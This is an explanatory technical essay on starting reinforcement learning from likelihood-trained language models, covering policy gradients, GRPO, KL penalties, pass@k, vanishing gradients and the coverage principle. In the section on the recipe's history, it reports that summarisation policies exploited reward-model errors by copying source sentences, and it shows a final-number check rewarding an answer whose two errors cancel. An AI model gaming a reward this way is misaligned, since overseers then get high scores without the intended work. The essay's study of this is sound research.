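# Starting reinforcement learning from a likelihood-trained sequence model: why it helps, and when likelihood and reward agree

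## What are the two objectives, and why are they trained in sequence?

A sequence model is a program that produces a sequence one piece at a time, choosing each one based on the pieces already in place. In text, the pieces are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Language models are the best-known sequence models, and their developers usually train them in two phases. In the first, called maximum-likelihood training, the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text. In the second, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more frequent.

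Likelihood training and reinforcement learning (RL) optimise different quantities, and improving one may not improve the other. Even so, RL on language models almost always starts from a likelihood-trained model. Writing down both objectives makes the reasons easier to see.

### A sequence model as a policy

Write x for a prompt and y = (y₁, …, y_T) for an answer of T tokens. The model, written π, gives the answer a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

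π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The same π can also be read as a policy, which in RL is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished answer as the trajectory. The network doesn't change, and the model is called a policy when the interest is in what it does.

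Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", whose answer is 102, and suppose that a likelihood-trained model divides its probability among five answers.

| Answer | Probability | Final number correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 102" | 0.20 | Yes |
| "102" | 0.06 | Yes |
| "20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 16, so 102" | 0.04 | Yes, through two errors that cancel |
| "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 112" | 0.30 | No |
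| "96" | 0.40 | No |

The worked solution, which ends in 102, and the mistaken one, which ends in 112, are identical up to the last number. The model produces their shared opening with probability 0.5, then continues with 102 with probability 0.4 or 112 with probability 0.6. Multiplying these gives the probabilities in the table, 0.20 for the worked solution and 0.30 for the mistaken one.

### The likelihood loss

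The likelihood loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training data:

L(π) = −E_data[log π(y | x)]

If the training data contain the worked solution, its loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of which 0.69 comes from the opening and 0.92 from the final number. Developers often divide the loss by the number of tokens. Pretraining applies this loss to a large general corpus and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with worked answers.

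Lowering this loss brings the model closer to the data in a precise sense. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q) under p; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the short derivation:

KL(p_data ‖ π) = E_data[log p_data] − E_data[log π] = L(π) − H(p_data)

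Here H(p_data) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied they are. It does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Suppose 70% of the people who answer the question in the corpus write the worked solution, 20% write a bare "102" and 10% mistakenly answer 112. The entropy is then 0.80 nats and the model's loss is 1.81, which leaves a divergence of 1.01. Training can reduce the loss by at most this divergence. A model that reached that limit would still answer 112 one time in ten, because the loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of answers in the corpus, including the mistakes.

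### Expected reward and its gradient

A reward is a number r(x, y) that grades an answer. With a verifiable reward, an automatic check supplies the grade, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running a program against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, writes the usual case as a function that returns 0 or 1. RL raises the expected reward:

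J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)]

averaged over prompts as well. In the example J is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.30. The answer with two cancelling errors earns full marks, since the check covers only the final number.

To improve J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters raises it fastest. For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all answers, so its gradient is the sum of r(y)·∇π(y). Replacing ∇π(y) by the equal quantity π(y)·∇log π(y) turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

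∇J = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Training samples an answer, grades it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the grade. The reward does not have to be a smooth function or have a known formula, because training only evaluates it on finished answers.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this gradient with the one for SFT, which lowers the likelihood loss by moving along E_data[∇log π(y | x)]. The two expressions differ in where the answers come from and in the weight r. Practitioners also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one.

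Suppose for simplicity that each of the five answers has its own adjustable score, which a softmax (exponentiate, then normalise) turns into a probability. The gradients on those scores are then:

| Answer | Likelihood, with the worked solution as data | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution, 102 | +0.80 | +0.14 |
| Bare "102" | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Cancelling errors, 102 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
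| Slip to 112 | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| "96" | −0.40 | −0.12 |

Likelihood training lowers the probability of the correct bare "102" along with that of the wrong answers, because the bare answer differs from the demonstration. Reward training raises the probability of all three correct answers, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Its push on each answer is π(y)·(r(y) − 0.30), which is proportional to the answer's current probability, so a correct answer with a probability of one in a million would get almost no push.

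A real network doesn't have a separate score for each answer. Its answers share parameters and often begin with the same text, so an update that makes the worked solution more likely may also raise the probability of the answer that mistakenly reaches 112.

### Fixed data and the model's own samples

The likelihood loss measures how probable a set of existing texts is under the model. Developers can collect the texts once and reuse them, and the model never has to generate anything during training. Expected reward, J, is the average grade of the model's own outputs. No corpus lists a grade for every possible answer, so the practical way to estimate J is to sample from the current policy, grade the samples and average the grades. Each update changes the policy's distribution, so the old samples no longer represent it.

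Large runs relax this a little to save time. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open language models, describes some runs that accepted samples up to five policy versions old and corrected for the mismatch with a capped ratio of new to old probabilities.

The order of training follows from this difference. Zhao and colleagues point out that training on supplied answers can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably generate, while training on its own answers improves behaviour in the states it reaches. A demonstration can raise the probability of the worked solution from nearly zero, but RL has to sample the solution before it can reinforce it. Likelihood training therefore comes first, to make good answers frequent enough for RL to sample, and RL then shifts probability towards them.

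### The KL penalty

Many RL runs add a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Call the initial policy π₀. The penalised objective is

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence in this formula measures the drift, and β sets the penalty per unit of drift. The two distributions appear in the reverse of their order in likelihood training. Likelihood training averages over the data, so the loss is large when the model gives real data too little probability. The KL term in this formula averages over the current policy's answers, so the penalty is large when the policy produces answers that are very unlikely under π₀.

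Two policies each raise the expected reward in the example from 0.30 to 0.85. The first scales the probabilities of the three correct answers up in proportion, to 0.57, 0.17 and 0.11, and scales the two wrong ones down in proportion, for a drift of 0.65 nats. The second puts 0.70 on the bare "102", 0.10 on the worked solution, 0.05 on the cancelling errors, 0.05 on the slip to 112 and 0.10 on "96", for a drift of 1.43 nats. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the first policy scores 0.78 and the second 0.71. The likelihood loss on the worked solution also falls from 1.61 to 0.57 under the first policy, but rises to 2.30 under the second.

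The penalty is a choice. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team trained all the RL specialists for its largest model without one.

### Measuring success with pass@k

For a 0-or-1 reward, expected reward is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. A broader measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If one sample succeeds with probability p and the samples are independent, then

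pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.30, pass@1 is 0.30, pass@5 is 0.83 and pass@10 is 0.97. In practice p is unknown, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct sample. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. Substituting the observed rate of 0.30 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.83, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

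The same paper shows how large the gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be. It tested Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, with likelihood and no RL. On 164 programming problems with unit tests, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the problems shown in the paper, a single sample passed with probability 0.005, which implies a pass@100 of about 0.39. The likelihood-trained model could already produce correct programs, though many of them appeared rarely.

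### How the two-stage recipe developed

Several groups were already using likelihood training as a warm start for RL in 2015 and 2016, before today's large models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied it to translation, summarisation and image captioning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues turned to RL because likelihood-trained dialogue models kept replying "I don't know", a frequent line in the data that fits almost any question. Their reward favoured replies that were easy to answer, new and coherent. They chose a policy-gradient method partly because it could start from likelihood-trained parameters. This is harder with Q-learning, the main alternative, because it estimates the future reward of each action, and those values can differ from a likelihood model's outputs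 by orders of magnitude. They also worried that the likelihood model was too dull to supply varied experience, so they first tuned it towards replies more specific to the conversation and started the main RL phase from the result.

These early rewards were formulas. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with human judgement. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices. RL then raised the predicted score under a KL penalty, which *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had already applied to melodies and molecules. For the style tasks, the order was already pretraining, SFT on books, then RL. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the result to the untuned model 86% of the time. But a learned reward is only an estimate of what people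 want, and a policy can exploit its errors. In summarisation, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers rated them highly, possibly because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy.

When an answer can be checked directly, the reward can come from that check instead of a learned reward model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it after SFT and a round of preference training. That last stage brought modest gains. On grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running RL on each of two SFT models, with a programmatic check for every prompt so that noise from a reward model could not dominate training. *What Broke &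 Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small-budget runs, also advises getting SFT right before turning to RL.

The order is a convention, and developers depart from it. Wang and colleagues recount that RL on DeepSeek-R1 showed reasoning can develop directly from a base model without supervised reasoning data. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. They next trained five RL specialists, merged their weights, and only then ran SFT to fill the remaining gaps. The 1.9 trillion tokens included instruction-following data and records of agents at work, so likelihood training on worked examples did precede RL, although it wasn't called SFT.

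Training in this sequence raises four questions. What does the likelihood-trained start provide that would be hard to learn through RL alone? When does a lower likelihood loss also make high reward easier to reach, and when do the two objectives conflict? How does the benefit change with the amount of pretraining text and the number of demonstrations? Any gain in expected reward requires the policy to move some distance from its start, so how far can it move before the harm outweighs the gain?

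## Why does reinforcement learning struggle without a likelihood-trained start?

A policy that almost always fails gives RL very little to learn from, because nearly every answer it samples earns the same reward of 0. A simple model with one parameter shows how quickly the learning signal shrinks.

### The gradient when success is rare

Take one prompt and a 0-or-1 reward. Suppose that a single score z sets the model's chance of success through the logistic function:

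p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The expected reward is p itself. Its derivative is

dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

because 1 − p equals e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries gets a push about 90 times weaker than one that succeeds once in ten, although it has more to learn.

Likelihood training on a correct answer raises log p instead. The derivative of log p is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is tiny. (Some RL methods aim at log p for this reason.) If training moves z at a rate equal to the gradient, the time needed to reach a 50% success rate follows by integration:

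| Starting p | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p | Time to reach 0.5, following p | Time to reach 0.5, following log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

For small p, training time grows like 1/p under expected reward and like ln(1/p) under likelihood. A bad starting point therefore slows RL far more than it slows likelihood training.

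### Groups in which every answer earns the same

These times apply to training with the exact gradient. In practice, the gradient has to be estimated from samples, and when success is rare, the samples often contain no successes.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

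A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers in a group earn 0, or all earn 1, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

If each sampled answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 16 answers fail is (1 − p)^16, which is about 98% at p = 0.001 and 19% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.001, lowering that chance to 19% by sampling more would take about 1,700 answers per prompt.

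Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show in *Goldilocks RL* that the gradient then scales with √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), if the group's mean and standard deviation match the true ones. At a success rate of p = 0.001, this factor would be 0.03 instead of 0.001. But at that rate most groups of 16 contain no success, so their mean and standard deviation rarely match the true values, and the average gradient in the one-score model is about 0.004.

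Wasted groups are common in real runs too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight. The rewards were all equal in 58.8% of the run's 16,882 training steps, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. It includes both all-wrong and all-right groups, so part of the rise may come from problems the model had learned to solve every time.

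### Starting from random text

For an untrained language model, p is far smaller than 0.001. If the model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it produces a particular 20-token answer with probability 50,000^(−20), or about 10^(−94). Even if a trillion trillion different answers would pass the check, the chance of success is about 10^(−70), too low for any feasible amount of sampling to find one.

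Because the probabilities of the tokens multiply, predicting each token better makes the whole answer much more likely. With a typical probability of 0.5 per token, the 20-token answer appears about once in a million samples, and with 0.8 it appears about once in 87. The initial policy's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good answers, therefore determines how much sampling RL needs.

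In early experiments with news headlines as the summaries, Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start within a reasonable time, even though their reward measured overlap with a reference text and so allowed partial credit. A good likelihood-trained model had a perplexity of 50 on one of their datasets, meaning that it was choosing among roughly 50 words at each step. A random model's perplexity would be close to 10,000, the size of the vocabulary.

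MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) began with likelihood training and gradually switched to RL. For headlines of up to 15 words, the network first trained for 20 epochs on likelihood alone. For the next five epochs, the likelihood loss applied to all but the last two words, and REINFORCE applied to those two. The boundary then moved two words earlier every five epochs, until REINFORCE covered the whole headline. For translation, the likelihood training lasted 25 epochs and the boundary moved three words at a time.

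| Task and measure | Likelihood only | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 29.16 |

These comparisons show that RL could improve a likelihood-trained model, but the failed runs show that it needed one to start from. It is less clear how much the gradual switch to RL mattered. Ranzato and colleagues thought it important for all three tasks, but *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the exact schedule and to other settings. Later researchers, such as Ziegler and colleagues, switched to RL in one step.

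### A small spread in reward gives a small gradient

Failure on every attempt is one case of a more general problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's own answers are nearly equal, whatever their average. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

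‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

Here V is the expected reward for the prompt, L is the length of the answer, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The factor γ measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to a change in its parameters.

A short argument explains why the spread matters. With the average reward V as the baseline, the REINFORCE gradient is

∇V = E[(r − V) · ∇log π]

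The softmax over tokens keeps the size of ∇log π below some constant C, as long as γ and the length of the answer are bounded. The size of the gradient is therefore at most C times the average distance of the reward from V, and so at most C · s. If every answer the model is likely to give earns 0.4, the gradient is close to zero even though the best possible reward is 1.

This result concerns the exact gradient, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't make the gradient larger. Razin and colleagues show that the same problem affects PPO, which was then the usual RL algorithm for language models. The optimiser Adam doesn't solve it either, because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and prompts with a wide spread of rewards still dominate. The gradient of the likelihood loss need not vanish in this situation, because it depends on how well the model predicts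 the demonstration.

To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from 2019 and 2020, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the pretrained model's reward had a low average and almost no spread. One was NarrativeQA, where each prompt is a passage followed by a question. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so it earned about the same low reward each time. RL changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under RL and 0.05 under SFT. RL also did worse relative to SFT on the datasets where such prompts were more common.

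These correlations could also arise because RL sampled too few good answers. A second set of experiments ruled this out by using classification tasks with few labels, where the team could compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several random labels for each input, then chose one label as correct and gave it a reward of 1, with −1 for the rest. For some inputs, the correct label was one to which the network had learned to give low probability. RL failed to reach high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while SFT reached it quickly. For a simplified linear model, the team also proved that RL needs time of at least order 1/s², while SFT needs time of order ln(1/s). When the reward is 0 or 1 and success is rare, s² is roughly p, so the scaling matches the one-score example.

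They then tried three common fixes on NarrativeQA: a higher learning rate, a higher temperature (which flattens the model's probabilities), and an entropy bonus (which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out).

| Training | Average reward on the training prompts |
|---|---|
| RL, default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
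| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so prompts with weak gradients still contribute little. A higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus makes the model sample other outputs, but there are so many possible outputs that few of the new ones are better.

SFT worked even with little data. With 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual SFT steps, the RL that followed still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The short SFT phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no spread in reward. A few demonstrations were probably enough to get the model to attempt the task, which gave RL differences in reward to learn from. These results come from small, old models trained without rewards learned from human feedback, and the 1% figure in particular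 may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Tests on later models

The connection between reward spread and learning speed also appears in larger models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. The variance of the reward under the initial policy correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward during the first epoch. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models.

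Choosing prompts whose rewards vary more also helps. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the standard deviation of the reward for each question, and gave the policy the questions with the highest predictions. On a set of over 3 million mathematics problems, five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters needed 28% to 64% fewer updates to match the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. This method concentrates samples on problems the model sometimes solves, so it doesn't help with those it can't yet solve.

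Problems that a model fails on every try remain common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been extensively trained, solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard RL dataset when given 32 tries at each. They then collected problems on which it failed all 128 tries. Long RL runs made only about 6% of a hard set solvable. Adding an entropy bonus or loosening the limit on how much a rare success could change the policy did no better, and both made the model's outputs increasingly random. Training directly for pass@k did worse as k increased, because that objective also requires an occasional success to start from.

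Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reached a similar result on the task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph. On graphs with ten long branches, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. They tried rewards for intermediate steps, finer credit assignment and an objective that favours diverse answers, but all failed. On small graphs, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, the same methods worked.

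The two teams got different results from adding easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the ten-branch graphs by adding graphs with five branches of length five. Qu and colleagues found that adding easier mathematics problems to the hard ones hurt, because RL kept improving on the easy ones while progress on the hard ones stalled. Whether easier problems help may depend on whether they need the same procedure as the hard ones. When Prakash and Buvanesh added graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and give up. When they added graphs with very short branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither strategy transferred to the hard graphs. Qu and colleagues likewise found that a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one caused a delay.

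Another way to restore the signal is to give the model part of a solution during training. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) measured an average reward of 0.091 on hard MATH problems without help and 0.790 when the prompt included the full solution as a prefix. A full solution leaves the model little to solve, so Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and trained on each hard problem both with and without it. Learning with the hint helped the model solve the same problem without it. On competition mathematics, the model's single-sample accuracy rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

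Both results also qualify the case for SFT, which helps RL when it makes good answers more frequent and leaves enough variety among the samples. Qu and colleagues tried SFT on the human-written solutions first. When they trained for several epochs, the model memorised the solutions and produced little variety for RL to choose from. When they stopped early, it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, saw a related failure in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They calculate that most groups of eight have equal rewards once p falls below about 0.083. After long SFT, p started at 0.187, but the model's answers had become so uniform that p fell below 0.083 early in RL.

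### Weak and strong vision-language models

If the main benefit of SFT is to supply successes, it should help weak models more than strong ones. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on four Qwen models that take images and text. They used about 50,000 demonstrations for SFT and about 30,000 problems from the same source for RL. They ran both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of visual mathematics problems.

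| Model | Base | SFT | GRPO | SFT + GRPO | DAPO | SFT + DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

RL alone raised the weakest model's score by about one point, and SFT before DAPO added seven more. On the strongest model, RL alone beat SFT alone, and SFT before DAPO made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues explain that the weak model's answers were mostly wrong, which left few useful comparisons, while the strong model produced a mix of right and wrong answers. DAPO can skip a group of answers that are all wrong, but skipping it doesn't give the model a correct answer to learn from.

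The pattern fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The demonstrations were correct answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter model, so SFT also transferred knowledge from a stronger model to the weaker ones. The strongest model in the comparison was one of these two teachers, so it had less to gain from the demonstrations in any case. It also scored only 0.6 points higher with GRPO than with SFT.

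### Why AlphaZero could start from random play

AlphaZero is the best-known example of RL that succeeded from a random start. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started with random parameters and no human games, and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and then lost none of 100 games against it. The full chess training run used 44 million games.

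Chess has even more possible sequences than a short text answer, so the number of sequences can't explain the difference between them. With about 30 legal moves in each position, 80 moves by the two players together allow around 10^118 different games, compared with 10^94 possible 20-token answers. But random chess games sometimes end in checkmate, which gives one side a reward of +1 and the other −1. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the same strength as the learner. A beginner playing Stockfish would lose every game and get the same reward each time, but a beginner playing itself gets both wins and losses. A mathematics question has no such opponent, and its difficulty stays the same however weak the model is.

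AlphaZero also got much more training signal from each game than a single reward. Before every move, it used its network's estimates and the exact rules to run 800 simulations of how play might continue. The network then learned to predict who would win and which moves the search favored, using the same cross-entropy loss for the moves as in likelihood training. So the policy learned by imitating its own search instead of human games.

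AlphaZero's search depends on having few choices at each step. Its network assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded chess moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. This leaves about 30 moves, so 800 simulations are enough to try each one more than 25 times. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, 800 simulations could cover at most 1.6% of the tokens once each, and no rule of the language rules out most of the others. For text, likelihood training narrows the choices by concentrating probability on a few plausible continuations.

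## When does fitting the data put probability on rewarded answers?

RL needs an initial policy that already produces some good answers, and likelihood training usually supplies one. But the likelihood loss doesn't include reward, so it isn't obvious why lowering it should make rewarded answers more likely. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) offers a partial explanation. Likelihood training tends to leave few answers in its data with very low probability, even when the model's KL divergence from the data is large. If the data include rewarded answers, sampling from the model can then produce them.

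### The coverage profile

For a threshold N, the coverage profile of a model π is

Cov_N = P_{y∼p_data}[ p_data(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ]

Cov_N is the fraction of prompt-answer pairs drawn from the data whose answer is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. A low value means good coverage.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into log(p_data/π) ≥ log N. The KL divergence is the mean of this log-ratio under the data, while Cov_N measures its upper tail. Two models can have the same mean but very different tails.

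The table uses the earlier corpus of answers to 17 × 6. Model A is the likelihood-trained model from that example. Model B is a new model that fits two of the answers well but almost never gives the bare "102".

| Answer | Data | Model A | Ratio of data to A | Model B | Ratio of data to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution, 102 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Bare "102" | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 0.00053 | 377 |
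| Slip to 112 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.8 |

Both models have a KL divergence of 1.01 nats. At N = 2, Model B has better coverage, with Cov_2 = 0.2 compared with 0.9 for Model A. At N = 4, Model A's Cov_N drops to 0, while Model B's stays at 0.2 until N passes 377. If a task rewarded only the bare "102", Model A would need about 17 samples per success and Model B about 1,900.

### Why coverage governs best-of-N sampling

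The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model, grades them and keeps the best. With a 0-or-1 reward, its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues compare best-of-N sampling with a target policy, such as one that always answers correctly, and measure Cov between the target and the model.

If the model gives an answer at least 1/M of the target's probability, about M samples from the model can replace one sample from the target. More exactly, if Cov_M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M · ln(1/ε), the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most Cov_M + ε. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, 93 samples are enough.

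Poor coverage also guarantees that best-of-N does worse than the target on at least one task. Let S be the set of answers to which the target gives at least 2N times the model's probability, and suppose the reward is 1 for answers in S and 0 otherwise. The target's expected reward is then its probability of S, which is Cov_2N. The model's probability of S is at most Cov_2N/(2N), so N samples include an answer in S with probability at most ½ · Cov_2N. The expected reward of best-of-N is therefore at least ½ · Cov_2N below the target's.

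The reward in that argument is chosen to match the model's gaps, and a real reward may be easier to earn. If only the final number is checked, Model B succeeds with probability 0.875, because it nearly always reaches 102 through the worked solution. Chen and colleagues note that coverage of final answers is enough for such tasks, and that it can be better than coverage of whole solutions.

### From KL divergence to a sampling budget

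A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage. Write t for the ratio p_data/π. The quantity ln t − 1 + 1/t is never negative, and its average under the data is at most the KL divergence, because 1/t averages to at most 1. Whenever t is at least N, the quantity is at least ln N − 1. A small average leaves little room for such large values, which gives, for N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1) = KL / ln(N/e)

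For Model B at N = 377, the bound is 0.205 and the true value is 0.2. No better bound of this kind is possible in general.

Suppose that the data distribution itself succeeds at the task a fixed share of the time. Setting the bound equal to a tolerated error ε and solving for N gives a sampling budget of

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

up to constants. With a KL divergence of 1.01, an error of 0.1 takes about 24,000 samples, and an error of 0.05 takes about 590 million.

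The budget becomes useless for long answers, because the KL divergence of an answer adds up over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat, and the budget for an error of 0.1 is about 22,000 samples. A 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats, and the budget for the same error is about 10^43 samples. This growth can happen even with good training. Chen and colleagues describe a one-parameter family of models in which any method of choosing a model from n examples can end up with a divergence of at least T/(4n), where T is the length of the answer. Yet best-of-N often works on long answers, so the KL divergence must overstate the difficulty.

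### What a finite sample misses

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the rarer one has probability 0.01. Maximum likelihood sets its probability to its frequency in the training data. With 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. The model then gives it probability 0, and the KL divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.01 for every N, because the only answer the model misses comes up 1% of the time.

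With 2,000 examples, the observed frequency is more than half the true one about 99% of the time, which makes Cov_2 zero. So a rare answer either appears often enough for the model to learn it or is so rare that missing it adds little to Cov_N. In this example, Cov_N is at most of order ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, although the expected KL divergence is infinite for every n.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this to general models. Let Π be the set of models among which training chooses. Let K(α) be the number of models it takes to approximate every member of Π to within α in log-probability, on every answer. Assume that Π contains the data distribution and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood on n independent examples. Then for N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

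Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) · min_α [ ln K(α)/n + α ] + [ ln K(c · ln N) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

where ≲ hides a constant factor and c is a fixed constant. The part before the plus sign is the usual cost of learning a distribution in fine detail, divided by ln N, so misses by a larger factor are rarer. The part after it accounts for answers that the sample happened to miss. It depends on Π only at a coarse resolution, at which models count as different only if their probabilities differ by a factor of N^c. Maximum likelihood can't avoid either part in general.

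Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy in the sense that its bound lacks a factor found in a comparable bound on the KL divergence. That factor is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio between the data's probability and the model's, and it can grow in proportion to the length of the answer.

The proof uses the fact that log-likelihood falls sharply when a model gives examples far too little probability. Suppose that a model gives 50 of 1,000 training examples at most 1/1,000 of their true probability. Those 50 examples lower its log-likelihood by at least 345 nats relative to the true distribution. To have a higher likelihood than the true distribution, the model would have to gain more than 345 nats on the other 950 examples by chance, which is very unlikely unless Π contains an enormous number of models. A model with poor coverage therefore almost never has the highest likelihood.

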